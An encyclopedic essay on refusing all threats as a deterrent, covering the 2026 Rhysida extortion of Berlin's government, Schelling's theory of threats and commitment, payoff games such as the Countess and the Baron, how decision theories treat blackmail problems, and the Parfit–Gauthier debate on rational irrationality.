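# Never Giving In to Extortion: Refusal as a Deterrent Policy

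## What is a policy of never giving in to threats?

A policy of never giving in to threats, or refuse-all policy, is a standing rule under which an agent (a person, firm or government) refuses every demand backed by a threat, however severe the threatened harm. The usual argument for the rule is that it deters extortion. Extorters gain only when somebody gives in, so an extorter who expects a refusal has little reason to begin. Many people know the idea from the slogan about not negotiating with terrorists, and the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the public stance of the United States as an example. The theory dates from the Cold War, when strategists tried to work out what makes a threat effective. Two of the main texts are Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), which prints a lecture from March 1959, and *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas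 Schelling (1980). Decision theorists have since argued about whether an agent should still refuse once the threat has been made and giving in would harm the agent less than refusing.

Berlin's state government refused to give in to such a threat in 2026. In mid-August, officials discovered that intruders had copied data from its network. Rhysida, a criminal group that steals files and demands cryptocurrency, claimed the attack. It advertised the data for auction on its dark-web site at a starting price of 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million, with a countdown of roughly a week, according to Antoniuk's *Berlin says it won’t pay ransom after hackers steal government data* (2026). The governing mayor, Kai Wegner, said on 28 August that the state would not pay. The deadline passed on 4 September, and Rhysida published the data. Coker (2026), in *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion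 Demand*, put the leak at some 1.4 million files, reportedly including payroll data, home addresses and emergency plans for terrorist attacks.

This is weak evidence for or against the deterrence argument. Refusal did not keep the data private, but the benefit claimed for it is that criminals attempt fewer attacks, and the press does not report attacks that never happen.

### Threats, warnings and bluffs

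A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying out the harm would also have a downside for the threatener. The target is the agent from whom the threatener wants the concession, and extortion is the use of a threat to get a payment or concession. Ordinary English doesn't clearly separate extortion from blackmail. Berlin's own English-language notice, *Wegner and Spranger*, says the city refuses to give in to "blackmail", while Reuters' *Berlin city government says it won’t submit to extortion after pre-election cyberattack* (2026) has the same two officials refusing "extortion". Legal philosophers are stricter. For Berman, extortion ordinarily means threatening to do something impermissible, and blackmail means wrongly threatening to do something that would be permissible in itself, so a threat to reveal a true secret may be blackmail. Because the incentives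 are much the same in both cases, "extortion" can serve for both.

Warnings and bluffs sound like threats but call for different responses. For Schelling, a speaker makes a threat when he announces an act he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion came. Where the speaker would have good reason to do it anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them if the trespasser stayed. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A bluff is worded like a threat, but the speaker would not carry it out. Ignoring a bluff does the target no harm, but ignoring a warning can do great harm, because the speaker will act in his own interest and the target's reputation for stubbornness does not change that interest. A sensible policy of refusing all threats therefore does not cover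 warnings or offers of trade.

In the difficult case between a bluff and a warning, the speaker would rather not act but may really do so. Commitment makes this possible, meaning anything that fixes an agent's later conduct so that it will not or cannot do otherwise. One of Schelling's examples is a driver who goes too fast to stop, leaving the other driver to give way. A threat or a refusal is credible when the other side believes it because the agent would in fact do what it says. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports the usual test in game theory, that a threat lacks credibility if carrying it out would not be in the player's interest. By that standard, most extortion threats are hard to make credible. Ellsberg made the same point when he described threats as having a built-in implausibility, since carrying out the punishment also hurts the threatener.

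### The Countess and the Baron

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, which is based on a model by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quantifies the handicap with a small game. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity. The Baron demands money for his silence, even though exposure would ruin him as well. If the Countess pays, she loses 10 units of value and he gains 10. If the Baron reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. If she doesn't pay and he stays silent, both stay at 0. Each cell of the table lists the Baron's payoff first.

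| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Four symbols describe the game in general terms. C is the payment demanded, here 10. H is the harm to the target if the threatener carries out the threat, here 100. K is the threatener's own loss from carrying it out, also 100, and G is any benefit the threatener gets from the harm itself, here 0. If the Countess refuses and the Baron carries out his threat, he gets G − K and she gets −H. If she pays and he stays silent, he gets C and she gets −C.

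These numbers meet the three conditions for extortion in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a related piece by Armstrong. First, the target's surrender must be the threatener's best outcome, and it gives the Baron his highest payoff, 10. Second, surrender must leave the target worse off than if there had been no threat, and −10 is below 0. Third, carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than backing down or never making the threat, and the Baron gets −100 if he carries it out but 0 in either of the other cases.

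Suppose first that the Baron has made no commitment. He issues his demand, the Countess answers, and then he decides whether to talk. The standard method for a game like this is backward induction, which means working out the last move and then reasoning back to the first.

If the Countess has refused, the Baron gets −100 from revealing and 0 from silence. If she has paid, he gets −90 from revealing and 10 from silence. He therefore keeps quiet in both cases. The Countess can work this out, so she expects to end up at −10 if she pays and 0 if she refuses. She sees that the threat is a bluff and refuses, and the Baron gains nothing from his demand. More generally, an uncommitted threatener with no later dealings to consider carries out the harm only if G is greater than K.

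Suppose instead that the Baron commits himself before making the threat. He might use a device that Schelling describes and give the compromising letters to an agent who gets paid only for publishing them if no money arrives. The Countess learns of the arrangement and believes it. She now loses 100 if she refuses, because the letters will be published, and 10 if she pays. She therefore pays, as she would for any sum smaller than H. The Baron never bears the cost K, because the agent never has to publish. His payoff rises from 0 to 10 because he gave up the option of backing down, even though the scandal is no worse than before and he is no richer at the outset.

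A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* asked what stops the Countess from having committed herself never to respond to blackmail. Suppose she has done so, and the Baron knows it before he acts. Binding himself to reveal would now give him −100 for certain, while leaving her alone would give him 0, so he leaves her alone. Schelling had already remarked that a person who seems too obstinate to heed a threat may deter anyone from making it.

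### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

When the Countess opens a demand already backed by a commitment, she chooses an act, which is what an agent does in the situation in front of it. If she binds herself in advance, she is choosing a policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a mapping from the things an agent might observe to what it would do on observing them. "Refuse if a committed threat arrives" is a policy even if no threat ever comes.

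Choosing between acts and choosing between policies can give opposite answers. Suppose the Baron correctly forecasts how the Countess would respond, and binds himself to a threat only when he expects to profit. Once the threat has arrived, paying leaves her at −10 and refusing leaves her at −100, so paying looks better. But before he has decided anything, refusing is the better policy, because a policy of paying attracts the threat and leaves her at −10, while a policy of refusing attracts no threat and leaves her at 0.

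The timing of Berlin's refusal matters for the same reason. Wegner announced it after the thieves had the data, so the announcement could not have deterred the theft. Only an earlier expectation by Rhysida that Berlin would refuse could have done that.

Decision theories handle this conflict differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, given what has already happened. A Countess who follows CDT and has received a committed threat reasons that nothing she does now can cause the Baron not to have sent it, so she pays. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, oddly, the same standard favors building an agent that would refuse, if the choice is made before any threat is sent.

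Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure that can run in more than one place, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the world return the same sum. The agent chooses the output that gives the best overall result, taking into account every place where the procedure runs or someone predicts it, including the mind of an extorter who predicts accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, conclude that such an agent refuses to pay even in "mechanical blackmail", where the extorter can no longer call off the harm.

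An agent is updateless when it acts on the policy that looked best before it made an observation, even after making it. When an updateless Countess receives the letter, she asks which policy for responding to such a letter looked best before it arrived. That policy was to refuse, so she refuses. More than one decision theory can be made updateless. For example, Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless variant of CDT.

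All of these agents would refuse a Baron who hasn't committed to carrying out his threat, so none of this matters against him. The dispute is about an extorter who looked at the target first and then really did commit.

### The thesis and its conditions

The strongest form of the thesis is that if an agent would refuse every threat, and every potential threatener knows this, nobody threatens that agent. The agent then never pays and never suffers the threatened harm, so it loses nothing by having the policy. No other policy could do better in the Countess's game, because her highest payoff in the table is 0.

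Yudkowsky illustrates the policy with a rock. A calculating extorter has no reason to threaten a rock, because it cannot respond, and an agent that is doing worse than a rock could simply behave like one. In the passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky adds that an agent does benefit from being able to respond to mutually profitable offers, but "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats." This argument has an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish agents that reason in a particular way.

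The thesis holds under four conditions:

1. The threatener forecasts the target's response correctly, and does so before deciding whether to threaten. A Baron who mistakes a refuser for a payer will bind himself and ruin them both. So will one who commits himself without looking, however well he could have forecast.
2. The threatener cares about its own costs. The −100 holds the Baron back only if he minds losing 100.
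3. The threatener gains nothing from the harm itself, so that G = 0. Strictly, the argument can survive a small G. With K at 100 and G at 40, exposing a known refuser would still cost the Baron 60. With G at 120 he would come out 20 ahead by talking, and his demand would really be a warning.
4. The threatener has no audience. Schelling observed that an unheeded threat can be worth carrying out as a lesson, provided that further dealings lie ahead. If exposing the Countess frightened a dozen other people into paying the Baron 10 each, he would gain 120 from an act that cost him 100.

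The Berlin extortion fits these conditions badly. A ransomware group probably loses very little by publishing stolen files. This group had advertised the data for auction, so it may have hoped for other buyers, and its future victims can learn from the news whether it carried out its threat. Decision theorists argue most directly about the condition of accurate forecasting. One commenter in *Iran and FDT*, a 2026 online discussion, objected to the common summary that FDT means never giving in, since the theory supports refusal only against opponents who simulate the agent well enough and act on the result. The commenter thought that this "almost never applies". The commenter gave no count of cases to support this, but anyone who recommends the policy to a real target does have to explain why the people likely to threaten that target would predict the refusal.

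## Why would an agent known to refuse not be worth threatening?

The simplest version of the deterrence argument assumes an extorter who never misjudges a target, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target, and he has written a computer program that would publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000. If he runs the program, it sends the target a letter, and the only way to stop it is for the target to wire him $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can't call it off himself. He wants the $1,000 but is afraid of incriminating himself, so he runs the program only if he predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter, and his predictions are always right.

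In the Countess's game, C is $1,000, H and K are both $1,000,000, and G is 0. Running the program earns the blackmailer $1,000 if the target would pay and costs him $1,000,000 if the target would refuse, while doing nothing leaves him with 0. So he threatens only targets who would pay. The same would be true if he stood to lose just one dollar, because a refuser gives him nothing to offset the loss. If publication cost him nothing, he would have no reason to run the program against a refuser, but no reason to hold back either.

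It is harder to say which targets would in fact refuse, since anyone who has already received the letter saves $999,000 by paying.

### What three agents work out

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three imaginary agents, each of whom applies one decision theory exactly.

Eve follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. She starts from everything she knows, including the letter, and compares E(V | letter, pay) with E(V | letter, refuse). Here V is her payoff, E is its expected value, and the bar means "given". The letter tells her that the program is running. Paying therefore means losing $1,000, refusing means losing $1,000,000, and she pays. (There is a wrinkle. If the predictor is truly perfect, nobody ever both receives a letter and refuses, so the expected payoff of refusing is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares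 have an evidential agent ignore any act with probability zero, which leaves Eve with paying.)

Carl follows CDT, so he compares E(V | letter, do(pay)) with E(V | letter, do(refuse)). The "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. Carl imagines setting his act by hand, updates whatever the act would cause, and leaves everything else as it was. The blackmailer made his prediction and ran the program before Carl opened the letter, so Carl holds both fixed. He gets the same figures as Eve and pays too. When he imagines refusing, he imagines a world in which a perfect predictor got him wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the flaw in CDT, since Carl knows how good the predictor is but leaves that out of the comparison.

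Fiona follows FDT, so she compares E(V | do(output = pay)) with E(V | do(output = refuse)), where "output" is the answer her decision procedure returns when given a blackmail letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, so when she imagines a different output, she must also imagine a different prediction. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees payment and runs the program, the letter arrives, and Fiona loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", he foresees refusal and doesn't run the program, so no letter arrives and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and the blackmailer, who can follow her reasoning as well as she can, doesn't threaten her.

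| Agent | What the agent imagines changing | Value of paying | Value of refusing | What the blackmailer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) | Her act and whatever correlates with it, given the letter | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Runs the program |
| Carl (CDT) | His act and its effects | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Runs the program |
| Fiona (FDT) | Her procedure's output and whatever depends on it, including the prediction | −$1,000 | $0 | Leaves her alone |

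Eve pays even though evidential agents are best known for taking predictions into account. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the player to leave behind a second box that visibly holds $1,000. Eve leaves the $1,000 because doing so is good evidence that the million is there, while Carl takes both boxes. If both boxes are transparent, Eve also takes both, because she can see the million and no longer needs evidence of it. The blackmail letter has the same effect, because she knows from it that the program is running. Fiona leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, and she refuses the blackmailer for the same reason.

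So Fiona would refuse with the letter in her hand, although a perfect predictor never puts her in that position. She takes the letter into account, because it determines which of her procedure's outputs she is choosing, but she doesn't assume it would have been there whatever she was going to decide. One commenter in *Quantum suicide, decision theory, and the multiverse*, an online discussion, thinks that with perfect predictors around, asking whether she should wire the money is a category error, and that one can only ask what kind of agent she is. Deterrence works the same way under either description, because the blackmailer acts on what kind of agent she is.

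Refusing this blackmailer costs Fiona nothing, however large the threatened harm, because she multiplies the $1,000,000 in damage by the probability that a refuser receives a letter, which is zero. She would still refuse if the damage were a billion dollars or the demand were one dollar. Carl would pay any demand smaller than the damage, so a blackmailer who could set his own price might ask him for $999,999. Fiona's policy depends on that probability being zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares have her pay once the predictor's errors become frequent enough.

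Eve is also open to a kind of extortion that involves no threat. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case called XOR Blackmail, in which an honest predictor finds out whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor then writes to ask for $1,000, but only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. Eve pays because people who get the letter and pay have clean houses, even though paying does nothing about termites. Carl and Fiona both refuse. Fiona takes account of a correlation only when something depends on her decision procedure. The procedure's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites, so she has no reason to pay.

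### Binding oneself in advance

Until the blackmailer makes his prediction, Carl too favors a policy of refusing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he and Eve would both pay to bind themselves to it. If they were sure that the blackmailer was about to consider them, any price below $1,000 would be worth it. All three agents therefore agree on the best policy but disagree about whether an agent needs a binding device to follow it. Carl needs one because he will otherwise reconsider when the letter arrives, while Fiona will refuse without one.

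Yudkowsky and Soares defend Fiona by arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that binding takes foresight and may take money, and an agent who doesn't need it saves both. Philosophers often accept instead that binding oneself to an act can be rational even when doing the act unbound is not. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* reports it as "standard lore" that being irrational is sometimes better. On that view, Carl is right to pay even though agents like him do worse.

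*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, whose title refers to the online forum where much of this theory developed, suggests that an agent can act as Fiona does without accepting her theory. The agent can regard refusal as something like cooperation with its past self, which would have wanted it to refuse. The essay claims that this leads to exactly the same recommendations as FDT. If this is right, a reader who finds FDT hard to believe can still accept the policy of refusal, though they need some other reason to care what their past self would have wanted.

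Binding can't give Carl everything Fiona gets, because the chance to do it may come too late. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case called Retro Blackmail. A researcher already has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost each side $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident the system will pay. Before she decides, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself to refuse. She knows about this chance and has to predict whether the system will take it, based on the old code.

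A system that follows CDT turns down the rewrite. It reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, so nothing it does now can affect what she finds. If she finds that the copy would pay, the virus is coming, and the system would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. If she finds that the copy would refuse, there will be no virus and the rewrite makes no difference. The rewrite can therefore only do harm, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might even pay $49 million to prevent it. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

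FDT recommends taking the opportunity. The researcher's copy faces the same decision as the system, so she will see it make the same choice. She then expects a refusal and does not release the virus. An updateless variant of CDT refuses in the ordinary case but still pays in this one. To protect itself, the system therefore has to choose a whole policy and also recognize that the copy's decision varies with its own.

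### From a computer virus to a rock

Soares and Fallenstein based Retro Blackmail on Counterfactual Blackmail, an earlier case in the same 2015 paper. Mechanical blackmail also comes from that case. In it, a researcher demands $100 million from an AI system that plays the stock market, and threatens it with a virus that would do at least $150 million in damage to each side. The virus lies dormant for a day while the researcher waits for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the virus with incriminating information and cut the demand from two-thirds of the damage to a thousandth of it. Paying is then far more tempting once the blackmail letter has arrived, but the deterrence argument is unchanged because an agent known to refuse still gets no letter.

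Another precursor is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma*, another story about the Countess and the Baron, adds a nuclear option for both players and credits Yudkowsky with the example. In the tactic it calls "nuclear blackmail", the Baron defects if the Countess cooperates and uses the nuke if she does anything else.

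Yudkowsky's remark about rocks comes from a passage where he returned to this game, in the May 2025 LessWrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*. Either player can press Nuke, which leaves both at −100, and each can read the other's program or has a track record to go by. The payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma show why he treats threats and offers differently. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

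A rock that always defects gets 1, because its opponent's best reply is also to defect. Nuking the rock would leave the opponent with −100 instead of 1. An agent that gives in to threats can do worse than the rock. If her opponent announces that he will press Nuke unless she cooperates, and that he will defect if she does, she gives in and gets 0. Responding to offers can help, because if each player can confirm that the other will cooperate in return, both get 2 instead of 1. An agent that accepts offers but ignores threats therefore does better than the rock.

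Yudkowsky's remark is broader than what mechanical blackmail establishes. The players in his example can inspect each other or rely on a record. A threatener who could do neither might threaten the rock by mistake.

### Which threats the argument covers

Fiona refuses only because the blackmailer's prediction depends on her decision procedure. Suppose he instead runs his program against everyone on a list, without predicting how any of them would respond. Fiona now expects a letter whether she imagines paying or refusing, so "pay" is worth −$1,000 and "refuse" is worth −$1,000,000. She pays, just as Eve and Carl do. FDT recommends refusal only where the threat depends on a forecast of the target's response, and the claim that refusal costs nothing holds only in those cases.

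Another commenter in *Quantum suicide, decision theory, and the multiverse* argues that a blackmail letter can itself show that refusing doesn't prevent the blackmail. If an agent would always refuse wherever refusing prevents blackmail, and she is blackmailed anyway, then refusing could not have prevented it. This inference is dangerous as a rule, because an agent who pays whenever she draws it from a letter's arrival will pay every time, and a competent predictor will send her a letter. She has to use other evidence, such as how the extorter chooses targets, to judge whether refusing prevents blackmail.

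People often leave out the restriction when they repeat the argument, as the commenter in *Iran and FDT* complained. The commenter distinguished FDT from the decision theory of dath ilan, a fictional civilization in the online novel *planecrash*. The commenter said that theory does contain a rule of never giving in but lacks a full explanation.

The commenter is right about what FDT recommends, as Fiona's answer to the indiscriminate blackmailer shows, but limiting the theory to "sufficiently good simulators" could mislead readers. Yudkowsky and Soares count a mental model or notes on scratch paper as a representation of the agent, just as they count a computer simulation. Soares and Fallenstein warn against the common mistake of thinking that only perfect predictors matter. An extorter who thinks "she never pays, so don't bother" has a model of the target, though a crude one.

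Much real deterrence doesn't need FDT. In *An interesting strategy, which seems related to FDT's prescription to ignore threats*, a discussion about the conduct of states, one participant describes how deterrence can work through ordinary causation. A state convincingly announces that it won't give in, and other states, believing it probably means it, use a standard expected-value calculation and decide not to commit to a threat. Carl would approve of every step, because making an announcement is an act with effects. FDT adds something when an agent has made no announcement and has no binding device, but an extorter can still work out how it would decide.

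Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory (FDT) does best in "fair problems", where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem, not on the theory behind the behavior. The claim doesn't cover cases where someone harms an agent for following FDT. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

Mechanical blackmail also assumes, without explaining it, a link between the target's decision and the extorter's prediction. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, an account of what would be true if a procedure returned an answer that it does not return. It also needs a measure of how similar two procedures must be before a change in one implies a change in the other. These gaps hardly matter with a perfect predictor, because the prediction matches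 the output by stipulation. But if a human extorter is guessing about a stranger from press reports, nobody can yet derive from the theory how much that guess should vary with the stranger's decision.

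## Is refusing still rational once the threat has arrived?

Suppose the Countess has a settled policy of refusing blackmailers, but the Baron sends her a committed threat anyway, perhaps because he misjudged her. His agent will publish the letters unless she pays, so she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. The policy was meant to deter such demands, and this time it has failed. If nobody else will ever learn what she did, refusing won't protect her in future either.

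A perfect predictor would never threaten the Countess, since the extorter in mechanical blackmail doesn't write to refusers. But real extorters sometimes threaten refusers by mistake, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what a refuser should do then. The main parties agree that the Countess may have done well to become a refuser, but disagree about whether that gives her a reason to refuse now.

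### The case for paying

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, imagines in *On Functional Decision Theory* someone who can keep a ruinous secret quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks the target should obviously pay. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, so even someone who follows FDT could be blackmailed. The target is also certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing is useless as a signal. FDT still recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", and the target can now only lose a dollar or be ruined.

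FDT recommends refusing here only if the blackmailer is unlikely enough to threaten a refuser by mistake. If ruin is a million times as bad as losing a dollar, Fiona refuses only when the chance of such a mistake is below one in a million. Schwarz can stipulate that it is, and his example then works as he intends.

Schwarz admits that the example is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. More usefully, he points out that the claim that refusers "do better" can mean two things. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better, but over whole lifetimes refusers may do better because they receive fewer letters. An engineer designing an agent should care about lifetimes, and Schwarz agrees that the question is sensible, but he doesn't think its answer tells the person with the letter what to do. In the comments under his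 review, he proposes another test, which is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish followers of CDT generally do best on that test.

That test is no more neutral than the one it replaces. Refusers gain by affecting which problems they face, so a test that leaves out how those problems came about also leaves out their whole advantage. Schwarz himself concedes that he can't prove his test is the better one.

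He also doubts that anyone needs FDT in order to refuse. A proud agent who follows CDT might rather take the blackmailer down than submit. In the Countess's game, refusing leaves her 90 worse off than paying. If she would find the humiliation of paying the Baron worse than losing 90, refusing has the best consequences even after the letter arrives, so CDT recommends it.

### Can she just drop the policy?

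Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, points out that a policy is less secure than pride. In his example, John blackmails Patrick, with a guarantee that it will never happen again. Since John is a good predictor, Patrick would have done well to adopt a policy of refusing. But if Patrick can adopt a policy at will, he can also abandon it at will, and once the demand arrives he is better off doing so. John can foresee that too, so the policy doesn't protect Patrick.

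Pruss's remedy is an agent that can lower its own utilities but never raise them. Patrick could promise not to give in, or build a robot that gives him a painful shock if he does. Suppose the Countess attaches a penalty of 95 to paying. Paying would then leave her at −105 and refusing at −100, so she refuses. She can't cancel the penalty when the letter comes, because that would raise a utility. She could make herself pay by also penalizing refusal until it fell below −105, but she would then end up at −105 instead of −100. So she leaves her utilities alone, and a Baron who understands this doesn't send the letter.

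This lets a follower of CDT refuse after the letter arrives, but only by making paying actually worse for her than it was before. Pruss thinks breaking a commitment in itself reduces the agent's wellbeing, whatever she feels about it. A reader who doubts that breaking a private resolution could reduce anyone's wellbeing by as much as 95 will think the original problem remains.

Binding is a different way to secure the policy. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a bound agent as someone who has turned their future self into an automaton. When the time comes, the agent carries out a plan without deciding anything. Schwarz accepts, at least for argument's sake, that ideally rational agents would have this ability and use it. On this view, a rational Countess might well refuse, although she could never rationally decide to refuse once she had the letter.

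### Parfit's desert island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests the same idea with two people on a desert island. Both are "transparent", meaning neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. One then turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he uses it to make the other man his slave. Killing the threat-fulfiller wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number.

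The slave can free himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who always ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him. The threat-fulfiller can see the change and knows that if he made another threat, it would fail and he would then blow himself up, so he stops making threats. Parfit thinks it is clearly rational for the slave to make this change, and also to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, if he can't change otherwise.

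By bad luck, the threat-fulfiller forgets for a moment that the other man has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die. Parfit calls the threat-ignorer "rationally irrational". He had good reason to acquire his disposition, so he isn't open to the usual criticism for acting irrationally, but refusing was still irrational because it was disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that if it is rational to make oneself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

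His next argument doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the coconut. The Self-interest Theory holds that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Suppose it also recommends acquiring the belief that ignoring threats is rational. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two conflict. If the theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for the belief. Either way, the usefulness of the belief doesn't show that it is true.

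This is a strong reply to anyone who tries to argue from self-interest that refusing is rational. It is weaker against someone who rejects the Self-interest Theory from the start, as the philosopher David Gauthier came to do.

### Gauthier's test

Gauthier thought Parfit was judging acts in the wrong way. He held that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, and that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the benefits of the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends. In *Morals by Agreement*, he wrote of Parfit's example, "We are unmoved," and accepted what his view implied for the coconut.

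In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) partly retreats. He discusses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich scholar who is good at detecting intentions will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make them ill for a day. By morning they either have the money or they don't, so drinking gains them nothing. Gauthier says they should drink it anyway, because someone who couldn't expect to drink it couldn't have formed the intention, and a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither.

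On this account, keeping a commitment is therefore rational when it leaves the agent better off than if they had never made the commitment. Macintosh (2022) attributes the negative half of this test to Gauthier, who holds that an agent should not carry out an intention if she expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. People who drink the toxin pass the test, but people whose threats have failed usually don't, because carrying out the threat leaves them worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence more than once, and he acknowledges that this result undercuts his defense.

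He applies the test to people who make threats. He says only that a policy of threat resistance may be the rational response to a would-be threatener, but the test is easy to apply to people who resist threats too. Suppose the Countess formed her resolution with only the Baron in mind. If she refuses, she ends up at −100. Without the resolution she would have paid and ended up at −10, so by this test she should pay.

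The answer can change if refusing is part of a wider policy, because Gauthier then compares refusing with never having had the policy. Suppose the Countess's reputation has kept away ten other extorters, each of whom would have taken 10 from her. With the policy, she is at −100 after refusing the Baron. Without it, she would have paid eleven times and been at −110. Refusing therefore passes the test, but it would have failed if the policy had deterred only eight extorters.

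Gauthier also holds that a rational agent can't sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one where the agent would lose more by carrying it out than the policy had gained or could be expected to gain. If the same limit applies to refusals, his theory can't support a policy of refusing every threat. The Countess would resist a threat of scandal but give in to a threat of death, so a Baron who understood her would threaten death.

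Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects to counting a disposition's past benefits as a reason to act on it now. He changes the island story so that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has been good for him when past and future are counted together, so Gauthier's revised view seems to require that he keep the coconut and die. Parfit asks why the man should keep acting on a disposition merely because it once saved his life. He then adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. If the man hands over the coconut, he will soon be free, so he can't even justify refusing by saying that he prefers death to slavery.

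Parfit suggests that Gauthier should count a disposition as a reason only while it is still useful to have. Handing over the coconut would then be rational. But a transparent person who thinks this way isn't a threat-ignorer. Anyone could see that he will give in as soon as a believable threat makes refusing disastrous, and extorters work by making such threats. Gauthier made a similar point when he said that any qualification to the disposition might reduce its value in advance.

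Parfit can accept this. He holds that the disposition is useful but the acts it produces are unwelcome side effects. A person can do everything possible to become someone who would refuse, while regarding the refusal itself as a mistake. Parfit agrees here with the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack even though retaliating would be irrational.

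### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice is a middle position. A resolute agent adopts a plan and sticks to it, even if a different act would now suit her preferences better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen agrees with Gauthier that one should drink the toxin, though many philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable.

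*McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, explains that McClennen's resolute agent must be able to defend her plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, rather than simply obey her earlier self. Her later self has a reason to cooperate because planning saves resources that she values at both times. For example, someone who can rely on her own resolve doesn't have to spend resources on devices that force her to follow through.

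The toxin drinker can defend the plan in the morning, since she is a million dollars richer for having been resolute. The Countess has a harder time defending hers, because she faces a loss of 100 and would face a loss of 10 if she had never been resolute. She can't appeal to other demands that her resolve has prevented or will prevent, since Schwarz's example rules out future ones and we can suppose there were no earlier ones. Resolute choice therefore seems to support refusal as part of a long-running policy that has prevented more losses than it has caused, but it gives her little reason to refuse a single mistaken threat when refusing would lose her more than her resolve ever saved.

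### The reply from functional decision theory

Gauthier once held that if a plan was rational on the estimates available when it was adopted, one should carry it out even after learning that it has turned out badly. He gave this up because it seemed to require ignoring new knowledge. FDT comes close to the view he abandoned, and its defenders don't think the new knowledge should change the decision.

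In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Fiona refuses to pay even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. The blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 9 times in 10,000. Someone who would pay always gets a letter and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 in those 9 cases, or $900 on average. Fiona chooses the policy with the smaller average loss and follows it even when it costs her $1,000,000.

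Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fiona should not switch to CDT, even temporarily, once the blackmailer's letter arrives. A procedure that switches whenever a letter arrives would pay, so blackmailers would target it. This also answers Pruss's worry, since Fiona sees no advantage in dropping her policy. They admit that refusing in real life is an "odd" conclusion, and that Fiona may seem deluded about what she can control. They reply that Carl is no less deluded, because in a deterministic world he too imagines acts that he can't really perform. They also think refusal looks less odd if a good decision has to take account of everything that depends on it, not only what the act causes.

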